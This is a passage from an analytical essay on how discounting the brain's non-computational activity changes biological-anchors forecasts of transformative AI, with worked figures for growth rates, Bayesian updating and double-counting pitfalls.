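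The exponent of 1.8 also applies only if the discount removes parameters along with operations, which isn't always true. Cotra supports her parameter count partly with a rough analogy between parameters and synapses, each of which carries a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second. On that analogy, removing baseline spikes lowers F but not the number of synapses, so P doesn't change and the exponent is 1.

Removing the cerebellum is an intermediate case, because it removes about half of the operations in the mechanistic estimate's middle case but only about 6% of the synapses. The requirement falls to 0.5 × 0.94^0.8, or 48% of its original value. Applying the exponent of 1.8 to an f of 0.5 would give 29%.

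### Convert the reduction into years

The last step divides the logarithm of the reduction by the logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute:

years = log(reduction) ÷ log(yearly growth)

At the measured growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold reduction equals 1.0 year of growth (log 10 ÷ log 10.7). At the 3.6 times a year that Cotra assumed, it equals 1.8 years.

| f | Proportional, 10.7 times a year | Proportional, 3.6 times a year | Power 1.8, 10.7 times a year | Power 1.8, 3.6 times a year |
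|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.1 | 1.0 year | 1.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.05 | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |

With Hilton's exponent of 2, the largest shift in the table rises from 4.2 years to 4.7. The illustrative distribution, whose average f is 0.48, shifts the medium-horizon anchor by about seven months at the faster growth rate and a year at the slower one.

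Growth could be even faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with the 3.0-fold used here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, though it notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. If physical computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, an f of 0.1 with the exponent of 1.8 shifts the forecast by 1.2 years.

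The right growth rate to use is the one expected when developers would reach the requirement, which may differ from today's. If growth has slowed to 2.5 times a year by then, the same discount makes the forecast date 4.5 years earlier.

The formula fails if growth stops altogether, and the discount could then determine whether transformative AI arrives by this route at all. If effective compute levelled off at 10³⁷ FLOP, for example, developers could not reach the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸, but an f of 0.1 would lower the requirement to 1.6 × 10³⁶, which they could reach.

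### When developers have already passed the requirement

A large discount can lower a requirement below what developers already use. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. With an f of 0.05, the short-horizon anchor's median falls to 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A forecaster who accepts both the anchor and the discount should therefore have given such a run a slightly better than even chance of being enough for transformative AI.

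Since no transformative AI has appeared, the forecaster should become less confident in the discount, the anchor or both. How much less depends on how widely the requirement could vary around its median. Suppose, for illustration, that the short-horizon anchor is right, f has a 20% chance of being 0.05 and is otherwise 1, and the requirement has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The chance that the requirement exceeds 7 × 10²⁸ is then 76% without the discount and 47% with it. The absence of transformative AI is therefore about 0.62 times as likely with the discount as without it, so the probability that the discount is correct should fall from 20% to 13%.

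If effective compute grew another hundredfold with no transformative AI, the 20% would fall to about 10%. When a distribution is this wide, passing its median without transformative AI is only weak evidence against it, but that evidence accumulates as compute keeps growing.

The same evidence counts against the anchor. Cotra made this kind of update in 2020, when she assigned less probability to amounts of computation that developers could already afford. She treated the probability each distribution lost as a reason to give its anchor less weight, instead of just rescaling what remained. This was one reason she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

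Her rule would be too strict for the newest models, because AI could already be capable enough and still need years to have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's. Runs from 2024 are therefore better evidence of a failed prediction than runs from late 2026.

The medium-horizon anchor does not have this problem. At an f of 0.05, its requirement is 1.4 × 10³², about 2,000 times what a 10²⁶ FLOP run now provides. The missing result is therefore evidence mainly against combining a large discount with an anchor that requires little compute.

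A forecaster can also keep both and say that something other than computation is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed two candidates in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025, continual learning (acquiring skills on the job and keeping them) and learning from less data. He was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the previous ten years, but he found these two "especially plausible".

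If a forecaster names a missing ingredient, the forecast date for transformative AI becomes the later of the date developers have enough computation and the date they have the ingredient. If developers already have enough computation, f no longer affects the forecast. The forecaster also has to say how anyone would recognise the ingredient and roughly when to expect it. Otherwise, a forecaster could cite a missing ingredient to defend a discount of any size.

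### Discounting twice

Lennie calculated his firing rate of 0.16 spikes a second from the energy the cortex has left after 87% goes to resting potentials and housekeeping. A forecaster who counts synaptic events at that rate and then keeps only 13% of them to exclude upkeep has subtracted the upkeep twice. This mistake lowers the estimate of the brain's computation nearly eightfold and, in the medium-horizon anchor, makes the forecast date about a year and a half earlier at the faster growth rate.

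A similar mistake can occur with algorithmic progress. Cotra's model starts with a brain-sized network and assumes that better algorithms will reduce its training computation, up to a ceiling for each anchor. If some of that progress consists of leaving out work the network never needed, applying a discount for the same work counts that gain twice. The forecaster should then lower the ceiling by the part of the discount that overlaps with this progress.

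Averaging other people's forecasts can also count a discount twice. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a March 2023 survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source that people deferred to on timelines. Some of those people may have already adjusted her brain estimate. Applying a discount inside a model with visible inputs is safer than subtracting a year or two from a published date.

### Discounting the brain but not the model

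An AI model also contains much that a given task doesn't use. A model that writes software has usually learned recipes and dozens of human languages. To compare such a model fairly with the brain, a forecaster who leaves out the brain's balance and smell should also leave out whatever the model doesn't need for software.

Removing it is easier for some models than for others. A standard network uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts network sends each token through only a few of its parts. Cotra mentions a mixture-of-experts network, GShard, that uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass. Its FLOP per token already exclude the idle parts, but its parameter count includes them.

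Cotra's factor of ten for less efficient engineering can also introduce the mismatch, because it draws on comparisons between machines and their natural counterparts. If the energy figures for those counterparts included upkeep, as total energy use normally does, the factor compares a machine with a whole organism. Applying it to a brain without its upkeep assumes more efficient engineering than the comparisons support. Someone who sets f to 0.1 to exclude upkeep should at least consider whether to raise the factor towards 100, which would cancel the discount.

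### Leaving out reasons to raise the estimate

By definition, f can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who adjusts the brain estimate through f alone can lower it but not raise it. Reasons to raise it require a separate multiplier.

That multiplier can easily outweigh the discount. Using Beniaguev's network for every neuron would raise the mechanistic estimate's middle case about a millionfold. A 5% chance that this is right adds 0.30 to the average logarithm, which nearly offsets the −0.32 from the illustrative discount. Carlsmith's odds are compatible with 5%, since he says only that the chance of a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10%. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall, but warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

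Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds even the evolution anchor's estimate, and thought that 25% would be defensible. Her date calculation assumes that, in that case, transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. Raising the 10% to 25% and shrinking the other weights proportionally would make arrival by any given year this century one-sixth less likely. Most discounts would have a smaller effect on the chance of arrival by 2100.

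### Treating a sufficient amount as necessary

Carlsmith's median of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of the computation needed to run one particular type of brain model, not the minimum needed to do the brain's tasks. If engineers can already do the same tasks with 10¹³ FLOP/s by a method unlike the brain's, discovering that 90% of the brain's activity is useless (an f of 0.1) doesn't reduce the computation they need. A forecaster who treats 10¹⁵ as a requirement would wrongly conclude that it reduces that computation by a factor of ten.

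A discount also weakens the claim that the remaining computation is enough. A brain's worth of computation seems sufficient because brains manage with it. Nobody has seen a healthy adult brain do the full range of human work on a tenth of its operations, so the lower figure depends on an argument about which operations matter. A forecaster who thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 60% likely to be enough should give 10¹⁴ a lower probability, and how much lower depends on the evidence for the discount.

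### Forecasting without the anchors

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates training requirements from how well models predict text, without using the brain. Epoch AI criticises Cotra's model for having many free variables and an extremely wide range of requirements. The AI Futures Project also sets its requirement without the brain, and wrote in December 2025 that trends in AI performance had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Forecasts like these do not use f, so the dispute about brain activity does not change their dates.

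A forecaster who agrees with Yudkowsky that biological figures are unrelated to what AI needs can't consistently count a claim that most of the brain is upkeep as evidence for early AI, or the brain's 20 watts as evidence against it.

Karnofsky accepts the biological anchors and uses them to bound the date of transformative AI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that Yudkowsky writes as if Cotra had assumed that transformative AI would come from modern machine learning. If the anchors only show when one route to it becomes affordable, a discount makes the latest plausible date earlier but needn't change the forecaster's best guess. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 on other grounds has no reason to change that forecast when the medium-horizon anchor moves from 2032 to 2030.

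Most forecasters give the anchors only some of the weight. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes tournament forecasters whose own timelines were longer than those Cotra's model produced from their inputs, so they evidently put a good deal of weight on something outside the model. If a forecaster averages several dates and gives the anchors' date a weight of 30%, shifting that date by 1.7 years moves the average by about six months.

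Adjustments for unknown errors can be larger than that. When Eli Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model in December 2025, he moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. A 90% discount on the brain would shift the neural-network anchors by about as much at the measured growth rate.
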